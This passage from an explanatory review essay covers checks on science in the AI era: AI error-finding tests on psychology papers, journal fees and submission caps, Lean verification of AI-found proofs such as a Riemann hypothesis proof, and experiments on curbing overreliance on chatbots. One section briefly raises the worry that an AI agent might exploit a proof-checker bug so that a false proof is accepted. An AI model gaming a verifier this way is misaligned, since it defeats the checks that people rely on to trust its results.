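| GPT-5.5, high reasoning | 71 | 512 | $0.30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60 | 356 | $0.18 |
| Refine.ink | 57 | 305 | about $50 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 42 | 203 | $0.03 |
| Reviewer3 | 30 | 125 | subscription |

Together, the systems caught 93 errors. Running the same model three times didn't catch more errors, so the benefit came from combining different systems. The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions. In one paper, Litvak had removed the authors' statement that they had reported all their measures, and none of the systems flagged the omission.

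Catalini and colleagues warn that using AI to check AI can create false confidence because the systems share blind spots. Litvak's results give this some support. If the first four systems in the table missed errors independently, about three in 100 errors would get past all four (0.29 × 0.40 × 0.43 × 0.58 ≈ 0.03), and adding more systems should reduce that further. But seven errors got past every system.

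False alarms may be the bigger obstacle. GPT-5.5 made about 440 comments that didn't correspond to a planted error, or 44 per paper. Some probably identified real flaws in the original papers, but Litvak didn't check how many. Checking them at three minutes each would take a person more than two hours per paper. Running GPT-5.5 on all 4.2 million of Elsevier's submissions would cost only about $1.3 million at the test's price, so the main expense would be experts' time spent checking its comments.

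Litvak also used a language model to match comments with planted errors, and only spot-checked the matches. Nobody knows how closely planted errors resemble those in real papers. The tests ran between March and June 2026, so current models may do better.

The overall catch rate isn't specific to psychology. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) planted errors in papers from eight subject areas, and Litvak reports that its best system found 71.6% of them. In the same study, a more elaborate reviewing system beat a single prompt by 10 to 18 percentage points on errors in claims, reasoning and experiments, but it raised the detection rate for altered mathematical symbols only from 45.8% to 47.3%.

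You et al. argue that AI reviewers should produce evidence that people can inspect, such as the result of rerunning a paper's code, instead of predicting the score a human would give. Predicted scores let a journal process more papers without checking any more claims, and authors can optimise their papers for them. They cite a 2024 experiment in which an AI assistant helped authors comply with a conference's checklist, but authors could pass the assistant's checks with made-up justifications.

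In *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs*, Ma (2026) doubts that better AI will be enough, because people who want publications without doing good research can keep using cheap, unreliable systems. Better checking would still make their papers easier to reject, so this objection is strongest where checking remains laborious or inaccurate.

### Fees, limits and stricter preprint rules

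Submission fees can discourage weak papers if their authors know the papers are unlikely to be accepted. Suppose acceptance is worth $2,000 to an author, and reviewers accept 60% of strong papers and 10% of weak ones. Submitting a strong paper is then worth $1,200 on average and submitting a weak one $200, so a $300 fee deters only weak submissions. At most journals, fees are probably too low or nonexistent to do this. Achim cites a census of 500 economics journals in which 22.6% charged a fee, with a median of $143. Fees also work less well as reviewers get worse at telling strong papers from weak ones, and they can exclude good researchers who have little money.

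A flat fee affects who submits, but it doesn't stop the weaker researchers who do submit from imitating stronger ones. Achim shows that a fee that rises with a paper's scope can stop this imitation, because it replaces the production costs that AI has removed. In an example with two types of researcher, once production costs are low enough, such fees restore the result the editor would get by seeing quality directly. In practice, the fees would be highest for ambitious research, and editors would need a measure of scope that authors couldn't easily manipulate.

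Journals could also pay reviewers from authors' fees. This might attract more reviewers, but Achim points out that paying by the hour or by the report doesn't reward care or thoroughness.

Limiting submissions makes authors choose their best work without charging them to submit. Freelancer.com already limits applications according to a worker's membership plan, and STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has set a limit for 2027. A cap affects only people who would otherwise exceed it, so it does little about large numbers of new authors who each submit one weak paper. It can also penalise a productive researcher with many collaborators.

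Preprint servers have less capacity for checking than journals, and some have tightened their rules. In October 2025, arXiv's computer science section began requiring survey articles, which summarise existing research, to have passed peer review first. Ma reports that arXiv made the change because AI had made papers without new results quick and easy to write. The rule saves moderators from judging each survey, but it moves the checking to journals and conferences, which are also short of reviewers, and it delays useful surveys along with poor ones.

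The engineering server engrXiv instead made its moderation stricter. In its *Wrap of 2025* (2025), it described an influx of papers that sounded technical but did not hold up on closer reading, and said it was declining about half of all submissions. It plans to recruit more volunteer moderators, so this approach also requires more human time.

### Sharing the checks that people already make

Much of the checking that scientists do is lost to everyone else because they rarely publish what they find when they work through a proof or run a paper's code. *AI-Native Academia Should Build a Community Verification Layer* (Zong and Zhang, 2026) proposes a shared record in which researchers attach such checks to particular claims in particular versions of a paper.

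Each entry would state how thorough the check was, from noting that the paper is relevant, to running the code, to independent replication and successful use in later work. That would keep readers from mistaking fifty quick endorsements for one careful audit. Researchers would record their own judgment before seeing anyone else's, and the system would direct them to important claims that few people had checked.

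One person's check of a paper can save many others time but may not be worth that person's effort. A shared record would help with this problem, and the proposed academic credit for good checks could give people more reason to do them. But credit can also attract low-effort entries, and AI could write plausible checks as easily as plausible papers. Zong and Zhang accept that people might flood the system and that even an "unverified" label could make a poor paper look more legitimate. They propose basic screening and a clear notice when no qualified person has evaluated a paper.

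Ma proposes making papers easier to check by having authors publish a "blueprint" with each one, setting out its claims, evidence and assumptions and showing which support which. Every reviewer and careful reader now has to reconstruct these links from the text. If a blueprint took the author ten hours and saved each checker one, it would save time overall once more than ten people had checked the paper. Few papers get that many careful readers, so blueprints may make most sense for influential work, unless AI makes them much quicker to prepare.

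A language model could also produce a tidy blueprint for a weak paper, so a blueprint would soon stop being a sign of quality. It would still show reviewers which evidence an author was relying on, so they could check it directly. Ma has built a prototype, while Zong and Zhang's system is still a proposal.

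## Mathematics: proofs that are checked before they are understood

Most ways of reducing peer reviewers' workload still require people to judge whether each claim is right. In mathematics, a computer can do much of that work by checking whether a proof is valid. AI began proving famous conjectures in 2026, and the checking kept up with some of its proofs. Mathematicians now have theorems that they know to be true but can't yet explain.

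### How a proof assistant checks a proof

In Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad*, a mathematician imagines getting a letter from an unknown person in Erode, the Indian city that Srinivasa Ramanujan came from. The letter contains a proof that could be brilliant or nonsensical, and finding out which would take hours of line-by-line study. If the sender had written the proof for a proof assistant, software could check the logic, and the mathematician would only need to understand the terms in the theorem's statement.

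Lean is the most popular proof assistant among mathematicians, according to *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026). An author writes the definitions, the theorem and the proof in Lean's programming language, usually building on Mathlib, a large library of mathematics already written in Lean. A small program called the kernel then checks that every step follows from the axioms, the definitions and earlier results. If the author drops a minus sign, a later step will no longer follow, and the kernel will reject the proof. The kernel applies the same rules to every proof, so the quality of the prose and the author's reputation don't affect the result.

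But the kernel doesn't check whether the theorem is the one its author had in mind. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a two-line example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem: if n is at least 3, no natural numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ. Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Lean accepts it as meaningful but would reject any proof of it, so the author would soon discover the mistake.

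A mistake that makes a theorem too easy is more dangerous. Suppose a slip in the code also required a to be larger than c. Then aⁿ alone would be larger than cⁿ. Lean would accept a very short proof of a worthless theorem, and only someone who read the statement would notice the mistake.

Reading the statement can take a long time. One Lean version of the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem, relies on more than 10,000 lines of definitions that aren't in Mathlib. The company Axiom has produced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a complete list of the building blocks of finite symmetry. Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and the Xena post's writer had not met anyone who had carefully checked them all.

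The best evidence that those definitions are right is that Lean accepted Axiom's proof. If a faulty definition had left a real group off the list, the theorem would be false and Lean would have rejected the proof. However, Lean could still accept a proof that relied on too broad a definition, because a list with extra entries can still be complete.

### The Riemann hypothesis

According to the Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, all the non-trivial zeros of a function that encodes the prime numbers lie on a single line. If so, the number of primes up to a given size stays as close as possible to its expected value. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) describes how Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude on 20 November 2026. He posted a four-page note and 17 million lines of Lean, but no paper. Reading the code at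 one line a second, eight hours a day, would take about 590 days.

The Lean community certified the proof the next day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) gives four grounds:

- Experts in Lean and number theory had carefully vetted Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis.
- Dozens of people had compiled the code without errors.
- Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's code proved exactly that statement.
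- Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the proof.

Mathlib's statement was especially trustworthy because it was older than the proof. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) had already described the project that put the statement into Lean, so nobody could have adjusted it to suit Alpöge's code. People only had to understand this short statement, because software checked the 17 million lines.

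The community used several checkers because the kernel is a program and can have bugs. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) recalls that AI models became very good at finding such bugs in 2026. Some people worried that an AI agent might exploit one instead of finding a real proof, although Breitner had not seen an agent do this without being asked.

One of the checkers, con-leche, comes with a formal proof that it can't accept a false theorem, provided that ordinary set theory is consistent. According to *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (De Moura, 2026), Claude wrote both con-leche and this proof under Breitner's close supervision. Claude also helped find the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, so con-leche alone would not have been a fully independent check. But Lean's official kernel had checked the proof about con-leche, and other people had written other checkers, so an error would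 have had to get past all of them.

In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) repeated the checks on computers at the University of Waterloo and also confirmed that the proof used only Lean's three standard axioms. Without the axiom check, an author could add the difficult part of a proof as an axiom, and every later step would still be valid.

On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, posted a proof of the same theorems in about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original length. Six kernels accepted it in a five-hour run. The shorter version is much easier to recheck, but it is still code, and it doesn't show where the ideas came from.

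Rubinstein has been writing a guide for human readers with the help of three AI systems. By 22 November it ran to 265 pages and derived the hypothesis from thirteen assumptions in the language of classical number theory, but it didn't prove any of them outright. Mathematicians therefore knew that the hypothesis was true before they had a full account of why. Nobody is likely to mistake 17 million lines of code for an explanation, but a fluent summary could easily create an illusion of explanatory depth.

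### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts at once, about 45% of them with some Lean code. It later withdrew three because of a sign error. None of the three had Lean code, and a complete Lean proof would have exposed the error.

Of the roughly 400 manuscripts without code, three were withdrawn. That is less than 1%, but it counts only the errors that people had found within about a month. If an expert needed 40 hours to review each manuscript, reviewing 400 would take 16,000 hours, or about eight years of full-time work.

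Readers can't assume that a manuscript's Lean code verifies its main theorem. Xena reports that for about 38 of the 290 theorems that came with code, or roughly one in eight, the code did not state the paper's main theorem. One manuscript announced a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its code proved only a corollary from later in the paper. OpenAI had never claimed that the code covered every main result.

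As of mid-November, nobody had run all the necessary tests on many of the other manuscripts, though there was no particular reason to expect failures. Compiling the code can also take a lot of computing power. Anthropic asked the Xena post's author to look at its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, but his computer ran out of memory compiling it. He succeeded only after Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

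Dozens of people checked the Riemann hypothesis within a day because it is famous. A corollary in commutative algebra will attract fewer volunteers, so the time of people who can read Lean statements is still scarce, even when software checks the proofs.

Authors could do more of this work. Taylor offers instructions that any mathematician with a subscription to a leading AI model can use to verify their own results in Lean. If a journal required this, a computer would check each paper's logic before submission, and reviewers would be left to judge whether the formal statement matches the paper and whether the result is interesting.

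Haste could undermine this. *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) supports a large, coordinated effort to put mathematics into Lean but warns that a badly run one would probably do lasting damage. One obvious risk is that later authors may build on faulty definitions without reading them.

### Whether a proof is worth having without an explanation

*A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026) contains a declaration signed by Tao and 24 other Fields Medal winners. It appeared on 11 September, a week after AI solved one of the biggest open problems in mathematics (Howlett, 2026, *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion*). The medallists accepted that AI could now solve major problems, but objected to companies using those problems as benchmarks. They called problem solving "only a tool and proxy" for understanding.

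The medallists' argument resembles the one about polished papers. Solving a famous problem used to be a sure sign of new ideas, because nobody could solve it without them. Other mathematicians then discussed and simplified the proof, often for years, until a student could learn it from a textbook. An AI company that rushes to announce a proof may skip the careful write-up and fail to credit earlier work. The medallists feared that if no mathematicians took up the ideas afterwards, they would have more answers without learning much from them.

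By 16 September, more than 7,200 people had signed the letter. Gowers (2026), in *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, agreed that mathematics faced a crisis and that people learn from problems they fail to solve. As a boy, he had tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem and instead discovered a useful fact about sequences of differences. But he denied that understanding is every mathematician's main goal. He wrote that some want understanding because it helps them solve problems, and he didn't want to tell them that their temperament was wrong.

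Timothy Nguyen, a researcher at Google DeepMind, went further in *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026). He argued that mathematicians routinely use theorems whose proofs they haven't fully understood, so a verified machine proof gives them more to work with. For example, mathematicians had proved many results by assuming the Riemann hypothesis, and all of those results now hold without the assumption, whether or not anyone can explain the hypothesis's proof.

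Nguyen is right that a theorem can be useful before anyone understands its proof, but the medallists' worry about where new ideas and trained mathematicians will come from remains. Much depends on whether people still explain results once they know the answer. They started explaining the Riemann hypothesis result within two days. They may be less likely to explain OpenAI's hundreds of less famous results, because explaining one takes a lot of work and has traditionally earned much less credit than proving it.

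### New tests for authors and job candidates

M. Levent Doğan, who wrote the other response in Proofs and Prompts, agreed with the medallists about understanding but pointed out that universities and journals had rewarded papers for decades. Some institutions have begun to change what they reward.

STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* describes the 99-member selection committee's concern that AI lets people write papers on important problems without understanding them, and that such authors could not answer basic questions at the conference. For 2027, each person may be an author on at most five submissions. Submissions are public and carry their authors' names, partly to encourage authors to submit finished work and partly to let reviewers use language models without breaching confidentiality. Authors may also use AI if they disclose it.

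Submissions rose despite the limit. The two previous conferences had each received about 800, and the committee expected 1,200 to 1,600 this time. STOC's public list shows 1,665, and there might have been more without the limit.

Each submission also needs a video of 20 to 30 minutes in which a visible author explains the work. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* don't require reviewers to watch it, but allow them to reject a paper just because the talk is poor. At 25 minutes each, the videos for 1,665 papers would last about 690 hours, or seven hours per committee member if divided evenly. Seven hours is a modest amount of time for extra evidence about whether the authors understand their work.

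It is weak evidence, though, because an author can rehearse an AI-written script and nobody can interrupt with a question. A correct paper could also fail because its author is nervous or speaks poor English. AI writing tools have helped many researchers write better English, but they can't help on camera, because the author has to give the talk.

Live questions are harder to prepare for. *How Will We Judge?* (Fortnow, 2026) quotes a statement on hiring by a group of theory faculty. The group proposes that committees consider at most three works from July 2026 onwards, chosen by the candidate, along with any number of earlier ones. It also proposes that committees test how well candidates understand those works, for example through a "chalk talk", in which the candidate explains the mathematics at a blackboard.

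Under this rule, a fourth AI-assisted paper gains a candidate nothing, so candidates have less reason to write one. But the rule favours people who had already published a lot by July 2026, since their older papers all count. Fortnow doubts that committees can rely on other evidence instead. He expects candidates to word their AI disclosures carefully once committees use them to judge candidates, and many recommendation letters already seem to be AI-generated.

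Part of the proposal, judging candidates on a few selected papers, has a long track record. Huiberts writes in *The New Hiring/Job Search Meta* that every hiring committee she has served on asked candidates for three papers, and that German and Dutch research funders also judge people on a few selected publications. But it is far from universal even in Europe, since only one or two of the jobs she applied for used it.

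These rules test whether authors understand their work, but they don't reward people for explaining someone else's proof. In *If math is more than proof*, Sanderson (2026) proposes academic credit for "motivated explanations", which show how someone might have thought of an idea. A motivated explanation shows the problem that a strange definition solves before introducing the definition, which a proof can simply start with. Readers can ask whether they see where each new idea came from. Sanderson accepts that people will sometimes disagree about the answer, and that no equivalent of Lean will ever settle it.

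### What other fields can copy

A proof checker such as Lean could check the mathematics behind a clinical trial's statistics, but it could not certify that the drug works, because it cannot check whether the patients took the pills or the nurses measured blood pressure correctly. Most research outside mathematics depends on facts like these, so even a perfect check of its reasoning would leave much still to verify.

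Other fields can still check a claim separately from the work behind it. People checked that Mathlib's statement meant what it should, and software checked the proof. A medical journal could require authors to state exactly which patients, outcome and comparison a result concerns, and to supply code that reproduces the result from the data. A computer could rerun the code, but as with Lean, a successful run would not show that the comparison answers the paper's question, so reviewers would have to judge that themselves.

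Ma modelled blueprints on a tool with which Lean users break a long proof into small claims that different people can work on. He expects blueprints to make arguments in other sciences easier to inspect, but not to certify them. A reviewer who knows only about blood tests could check that part of a trial and leave the statistics to someone else.

Independent checks are also useful outside mathematics. Two teams that analyse the same data with separately written programs are unlikely to make the same coding mistake, though both will be wrong if the data are. AI can also help find inconsistencies in prose. In *Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini*, Woodruff, Cohen-Addad and colleagues (2026) describe a model that found a fatal flaw in a cryptography preprint after they had it criticise and revise its own review. The preprint's definition required perfect consistency, but its construction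 achieved only a weaker, statistical kind. A person can confirm a flaw like that by comparing two passages, but a model finding no flaw is much weaker evidence of correctness than a kernel accepting a proof.

The chalk talk needs the least adaptation. A biologist or historian can answer questions about three papers as easily as a mathematician can, and a committee can find out in an hour whether the speaker understands what he or she wrote. The committee still has to check separately whether the papers are right, because a person can explain a false result well.

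## What reduces overreliance

Researchers have mostly tried to reduce overreliance by changing what a chatbot shows people or what they must do before accepting its answer. This is because nobody can make someone with a sore back check an answer about ibuprofen, the way a journal can make authors submit code or answer questions about their work. Some of these changes help people tell right answers from wrong ones, while others only make people accept fewer or more answers overall.

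### Why lower trust can leave people worse off

Suppose a chatbot gets 95 of 100 questions right, and a reader who can't tell which answers are wrong adopts 80% of them. A warning then makes the reader more suspicious of every answer, so they adopt only 60%. Each cell in the table below gives the number of answers before and after the warning.

| | Reader adopts the answer | Reader rejects the answer |
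|---|---|---|
| Chatbot is right | 76 → 57 | 19 → 38 |
| Chatbot is wrong | 4 → 3 | 1 → 2 |

The warning cuts overreliance by a quarter, but the reader also rejects 19 more right answers for each error avoided. If they go without those answers, they are worse off unless one false belief does more harm than 19 true ones do good. If they look up everything they reject, they can recover the right answers, but they make 20 extra checks to avoid one error.

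Researchers can detect this drawback only if they also test an intervention on correct answers. Liao and Sundar's experiment with verification buttons couldn't detect it because every answer in it was false.

### Wording that admits doubt

The Steyvers experiments used a simulation to estimate the benefit of matching a model's wording to its confidence. *I'm Not Sure, But…* (2024) reports a 2023 experiment in which people did see hedged answers. The 404 participants, all US adults, answered eight yes-or-no medical questions and could search the web. One group had no AI, and the others saw answers based on replies from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing, half of which were wrong. In two of these groups, half of the answers began with a hedge, either first-person ("I'm not sure, but…") or impersonal ("It's unclear, but…").

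On questions the AI got wrong, people who saw only plain answers were right 33.0% of the time, compared with 40.1% for those who saw impersonal hedges and 47.8% for those who saw first-person hedges. On questions the AI got right, all three groups scored between 88% and 91%. Each group took roughly two minutes per question.

Compared with unhedged answers in the same group, answers with first-person hedges raised people's accuracy by about 8 points where the AI was wrong and lowered it by 3 or 4 where it was right. With impersonal hedges, the gain was 15 points and the loss was 12. Hedging therefore helps overall when half the AI's answers are wrong. If 95% were right, hedges like these would cause more errors than they prevented.

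The researchers placed the hedges at random, so people couldn't use them to tell which answers were wrong. The hedges probably helped because they led people to check other sources. In the first-person group, participants reported searching the web for 34% of the hedged answers and 23% of the unhedged ones. Hedges that appeared mainly on wrong answers should help more, since people would spend less effort checking correct ones.

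### Marking the doubtful parts

A chatbot can also mark individual figures in which it has low confidence. In *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making*, Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) asked people to choose between pairs of SUVs by comparing cargo space with length. All 120 participants in their second experiment used a search tool built on OpenAI's GPT-3. For some, the tool highlighted a number in red if the model gave it a probability of 50% or less. For others, it also highlighted the remaining numbers in green.

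The tool tended to get the last of the three questions wrong because it confused cargo space with the seats up and cargo space with the seats down. On that question, only 26% of people without highlighting chose the right car, compared with 53% of those shown red highlighting and 58% of those shown red and green. All three groups did about equally well on the two easy questions, so highlighting helped people when the tool was wrong without noticeably harming their use of its right answers. It didn't significantly change how reliable people considered the tool.

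The drawback of highlighting was some extra searching. An earlier version of the paper, *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* (2023), reports how many people followed up after first asking for the whole comparison at once. With highlighting, 5 of 24 followed up on the second question, where the tool was usually right, and 15 of 31 did so on the third, which was the hard one. Without highlighting, 2 of 19 followed up on each question. About half of the people who saw a warning colour on the hard question still didn't look further.

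Follow-up queries worked unusually well here because the researchers had supplied the model with the correct measurements for every query except the first one on the hard question. Someone who asks an ordinary chatbot again may get the same mistake. The researchers had also picked a question on which the model was wrong and unsure, and highlighting can't help with errors the model makes confidently.

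### Models that report their own uncertainty

Hedges and highlights are only as useful as the estimates of uncertainty they are based on. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* uses the term "faithful uncertainty" for wording that expresses doubt when the model would probably contradict itself if asked again. The paper proposes counting a wrong answer as a hallucination only if the model states it confidently.

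Suppose a well-calibrated model is 60% confident in each of ten answers, so six are right. Withholding all ten would lose the six right answers along with the four wrong ones, while hedging would give the user all ten, marked as guesses. The paper argues that withholding will continue to lose many right answers. Even with an AUC of 0.85, the top of the range models now reach on realistic factual questions, cutting errors from 25% to 5% would discard about 28% of right answers. The loss would become negligible only at an AUC of about 0.95.

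In principle, a model can match its wording to its internal uncertainty without being able to tell whether its answers are correct, but this is difficult to train. Developers would have to teach hedging with fixed examples, although the model's knowledge changes during training. If an example teaches it to answer "I don't know" to a question it can answer, it learns to express doubt even when its internal uncertainty is low. It could also learn to hedge whenever a question mentions something obscure, without using its internal uncertainty. Later training on human preferences tends to make models overconfident, which can undo the hedging training.

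The paper also argues that models should distinguish between reasons for doubt, because the user should clarify an ambiguous question but look elsewhere if the model lacks the fact. It responds to the objection that people prefer decisive answers by arguing that a model can express doubt about a single date or line of code without hedging the rest of the answer.

Expressions of uncertainty help only if readers respond to them sensibly. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on answers beginning "I'm fairly sure it's" 68% of the time, "I'm pretty sure it's" 52% of the time, and "I'm not sure, maybe it's" only 4% of the time. If people discard nearly every answer that begins with "I'm not sure", they lose the correct ones too, as they would if the model had withheld them.

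Hedges help users decide which answers to check. Imagine 100 answers, of which 80 are confident and 95% right, and 20 are hedged and 60% right. That makes 4 confident errors and 8 hedged ones. Someone who thoroughly checks the 20 hedged answers will find 8 errors, while someone who checks 20 answers at random will find 2.4 on average. Checking only the hedged answers still misses the 4 confident errors. Removing those would require checking the confident answers too, or a more accurate model.

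### Explanations, sources and contradictions

Chatbots usually support an answer with an explanation, links or both. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) varied explanations and links independently in an experiment with 308 US adults. Each participant got eight hard two-option questions, such as whether lungs or skin contain a higher percentage of water. With each question, they saw one prepared answer from a fictional AI that was right half the time.

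| The answer came with | Followed when right | Followed when wrong | Minutes when right | Minutes when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 67.2% | 78.2% | 1.05 | 0.89 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 1.08 | 1.05 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 1.24 | 1.39 |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 1.30 | 1.44 |

Participants often followed wrong answers more readily than right ones because the researchers had chosen questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong, so the comparisons between rows are more informative. Explanations made people follow the AI more, whether it was right or wrong. Sources had the desired effect of making them follow right answers more and wrong answers less.

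Chatbots rarely leave out the explanation, so the realistic choice is whether to add sources to it. Adding them made people about 6 points less likely to adopt wrong answers and slightly more likely to adopt right ones, but each question took 13 to 23 seconds longer.

Removing the explanation and leaving only the sources would reduce overreliance further, from 76.9% to 68.2%, but people would also follow fewer right answers. If they behaved the same way with a more accurate AI, removing the explanation would make them less accurate overall once the AI was right more than about 57% of the time. At 95%, they would get nearly 6 fewer questions right in every 100.

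Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a source link, and only 45 opened one on all four questions that included links. When the AI was wrong, people answered correctly 37.0% of the time if they opened a source and 24.2% if they didn't. Careful people may be more likely to open sources, so opening them may not account for the whole difference. Questions took an average of 2.1 minutes when people opened a source, about twice as long as when they didn't.

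Kim and colleagues linked to real, relevant pages that were mostly accurate, so a reader could discover an error in the chatbot's answer by opening one. A link to a weak or irrelevant page might only make a wrong answer look better supported. That may be why the physicians resisted wrong recommendations far less often when the recommendations came with a citation.

Some wrong explanations contradicted themselves. One put the share of South Americans living in Brazil at more than two thirds, but gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent. People followed 69.7% of these inconsistent wrong answers, compared with 83.3% of the consistent ones. But only three of the twelve wrong explanations were inconsistent, so something else about those three questions could explain the gap. None of the right answers contained a contradiction, so the results don't show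 how often people would reject a right answer because of a harmless inconsistency.

### Making people think before they accept

A cognitive forcing function is a step that users must complete before they can go on, such as giving their own answer first. Buçinca and colleagues (2021) found that such steps reduced overreliance more than explanations did. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) write in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* that people also tended to find the most effective steps frustrating or cumbersome.

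Ghosh and colleagues tested forcing steps on a newer kind of task. They gave 214 people five writing tasks, each with an AI's plan and a finished draft, and planted errors in three of the five. Before judging the draft, some participants had to identify the plan's assumptions, some had to work out what would happen if a step changed, and some had to do both. A control group did neither.

People who looked for assumptions accepted the fewest flawed drafts and rejected the fewest sound ones. However, the only significant difference was between them and the "what if" group, which accepted the most flawed drafts. Neither step worked significantly better than having no step. Participants still found the "what if" questions more helpful, so people's opinion of a forcing step is a poor guide to whether it works. The steps didn't measurably increase mental workload.

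A second analysis, which adjusted for differences between participants and tasks, exactly reversed the order of all four groups in accuracy, putting the assumptions group below the control group. It also reversed which tasks were harder. That pattern suggests a coding mistake in one of the analyses, and until someone resolves it, the experiment can't show whether looking for assumptions helps.

Working alone before using the chatbot has clearer support, at least for reasoning. Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026), in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, asked 393 people to read conflicting documents and write an essay defending a decision. Each person had access to a chatbot for the first third of the task, the last third, all of it or none of it. People who began alone wrote better essays than those who had the chatbot from the start when they had 30 minutes,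 but worse ones when they had only 10.

Having the chatbot from the start also impaired people's memory of the documents when they had 30 minutes. They rated their critical thinking about the same in every condition, so they probably wouldn't have noticed the difference. The experiment measured the quality of people's arguments, not whether they adopted wrong answers, so it supports thinking first but doesn't show that this protects people from a chatbot's errors. The pathologists who recorded an estimate before seeing the AI's were rarely misled, but there was no comparison group that saw the AI's estimate first.

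### When the chatbot asks questions first

Many chatbots now ask about a user's preferences before they answer. This can produce a more suitable answer, but Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found in *Is That Clear?* that people examined the answer less after being asked these questions.

In one study, 180 people each made three everyday decisions, such as choosing a smart lock that someone could install within a week. Half of them first answered two questions about their preferences. One of the three recommendations met every stated requirement, and the other two each broke one. For example, one lock would take two weeks to arrive.

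People who had answered the questions accepted 76% of the sound recommendations unchanged, compared with 61% in the other group. They also accepted 52% of the flawed ones, compared with 39%. They spent an average of 55 seconds reading each recommendation, not counting the time they spent answering the questions, while the other group spent 81 seconds. Their general trust in the assistant was no higher.

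Some of the extra acceptance was reasonable, because the recommendations now matched people's preferences. The gap in acceptance between sound and flawed recommendations also hardly changed (22 points without questions, 24 with them), so the questions made people accept more advice without making them much worse at telling good advice from bad. With a very accurate assistant, that could be a net benefit.

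The questions did draw attention away from errors on the topics they covered. Among people who had answered them, 60% accepted a recommendation with an error on a topic the assistant had asked about, compared with 43% when the error was on another topic. They may have assumed that the assistant had dealt with anything it had discussed with them.

### Warnings, training and AI literacy

General warnings are easy to add but seem to do little. The icon in Liao and Sundar's experiment didn't lower trust, and in studies of repeated statements, general warnings made no detectable difference to belief. Even a warning that worked would have the problem in the first table, since a notice under every answer gives no reason to doubt one more than another.

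Teaching people about AI can correct some misunderstandings. In a preliminary study by Kim and colleagues, 16 people answered questions with ChatGPT while thinking aloud. Nine thought its explanations described, at least partly accurately, how it had reached its answers. The three who firmly rejected this all knew a lot about language models. But the study doesn't show that they were better at spotting wrong answers, and familiarity with AI can have the opposite effect. In the experiment with forcing steps, people who used AI tools more were less likely to revise their first opinion of a draft.

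Telling people to check answers may not help much if they believe they already do. In the experiment with clarifying questions, 143 of 180 participants reported that they always or often compared options and checked details when using AI. Yet in both groups, people named the planted error in fewer than four in ten flawed recommendations. The errors were fairly easy to find, because participants could check each recommendation against a short list of requirements beside it. In a pilot with 21 people, six noticed a broken requirement, but only one noticed a factual error that contradicted a linked source.

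None of these experiments tested a course in AI literacy. Practice with feedback looks more promising than teaching facts about how models work. Shaw and Nave's participants rejected more wrong advice when they were paid for right answers and learned the results immediately. A course could have students judge real chatbot answers in their own field and then show them which were wrong. Researchers would have to test the students later, on right answers as well as wrong ones, to find out whether the course worked.

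### Whether the effects last

Almost all the evidence on these measures comes from single sessions. The experiments with hedges, sources and clarifying questions typically took between 15 and 21 minutes, and the one with forcing steps took about an hour. People may respond differently to these measures after seeing them every day for a year.

If a chatbot is rarely wrong, flags on its doubtful answers would mostly be false alarms. Suppose it gets 2% of answers wrong, and its flags catch 80% of the errors but also mark 10% of the right answers. In 1,000 answers, there would be 16 correct flags and 98 false ones. Someone who has to check about six right answers for every wrong one may start ignoring the flags, particularly if each check takes several minutes. The error rate was much higher in the SUV experiment, where the model usually got one question in three wrong.

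*Who Does What?* (2026) cites work on "alert fatigue" among physicians and notes that forcing steps may sometimes make automation bias worse. Hedges could lose their effect over time in the same way, or they could become more effective if people find that the flagged answers are wrong more often. Which happens probably depends on how well the model's hedges separate wrong answers from right ones, so a one-session experiment with random hedges can't settle it.

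### A checking routine

No one has tested a complete routine for checking a chatbot's answers, but the experiments give some support to each of these steps:

1. **Decide whether the answer is worth checking.** This follows from weighing the time a check takes against the likely cost of an error. It is arithmetic, and nobody has shown that people who use it make better decisions.
2. **Think about the question before asking, if there is time.** Zhi and colleagues' experiment supports this for essays written in 30 minutes, but not in 10. It hasn't been shown to reduce the adoption of wrong answers.
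3. **Compare the answer with the original request and look for contradictions.** This would have exposed every planted error in the experiment with clarifying questions. Liu and colleagues also found that people who let few errors through tended to read the task carefully at the start, but that is only a correlation.
4. **Start with whatever the chatbot marks as doubtful.** Highlighting helped people in a controlled experiment, though only with errors the model was unsure about.
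5. **Check the important claim somewhere else.** This has the strongest support.

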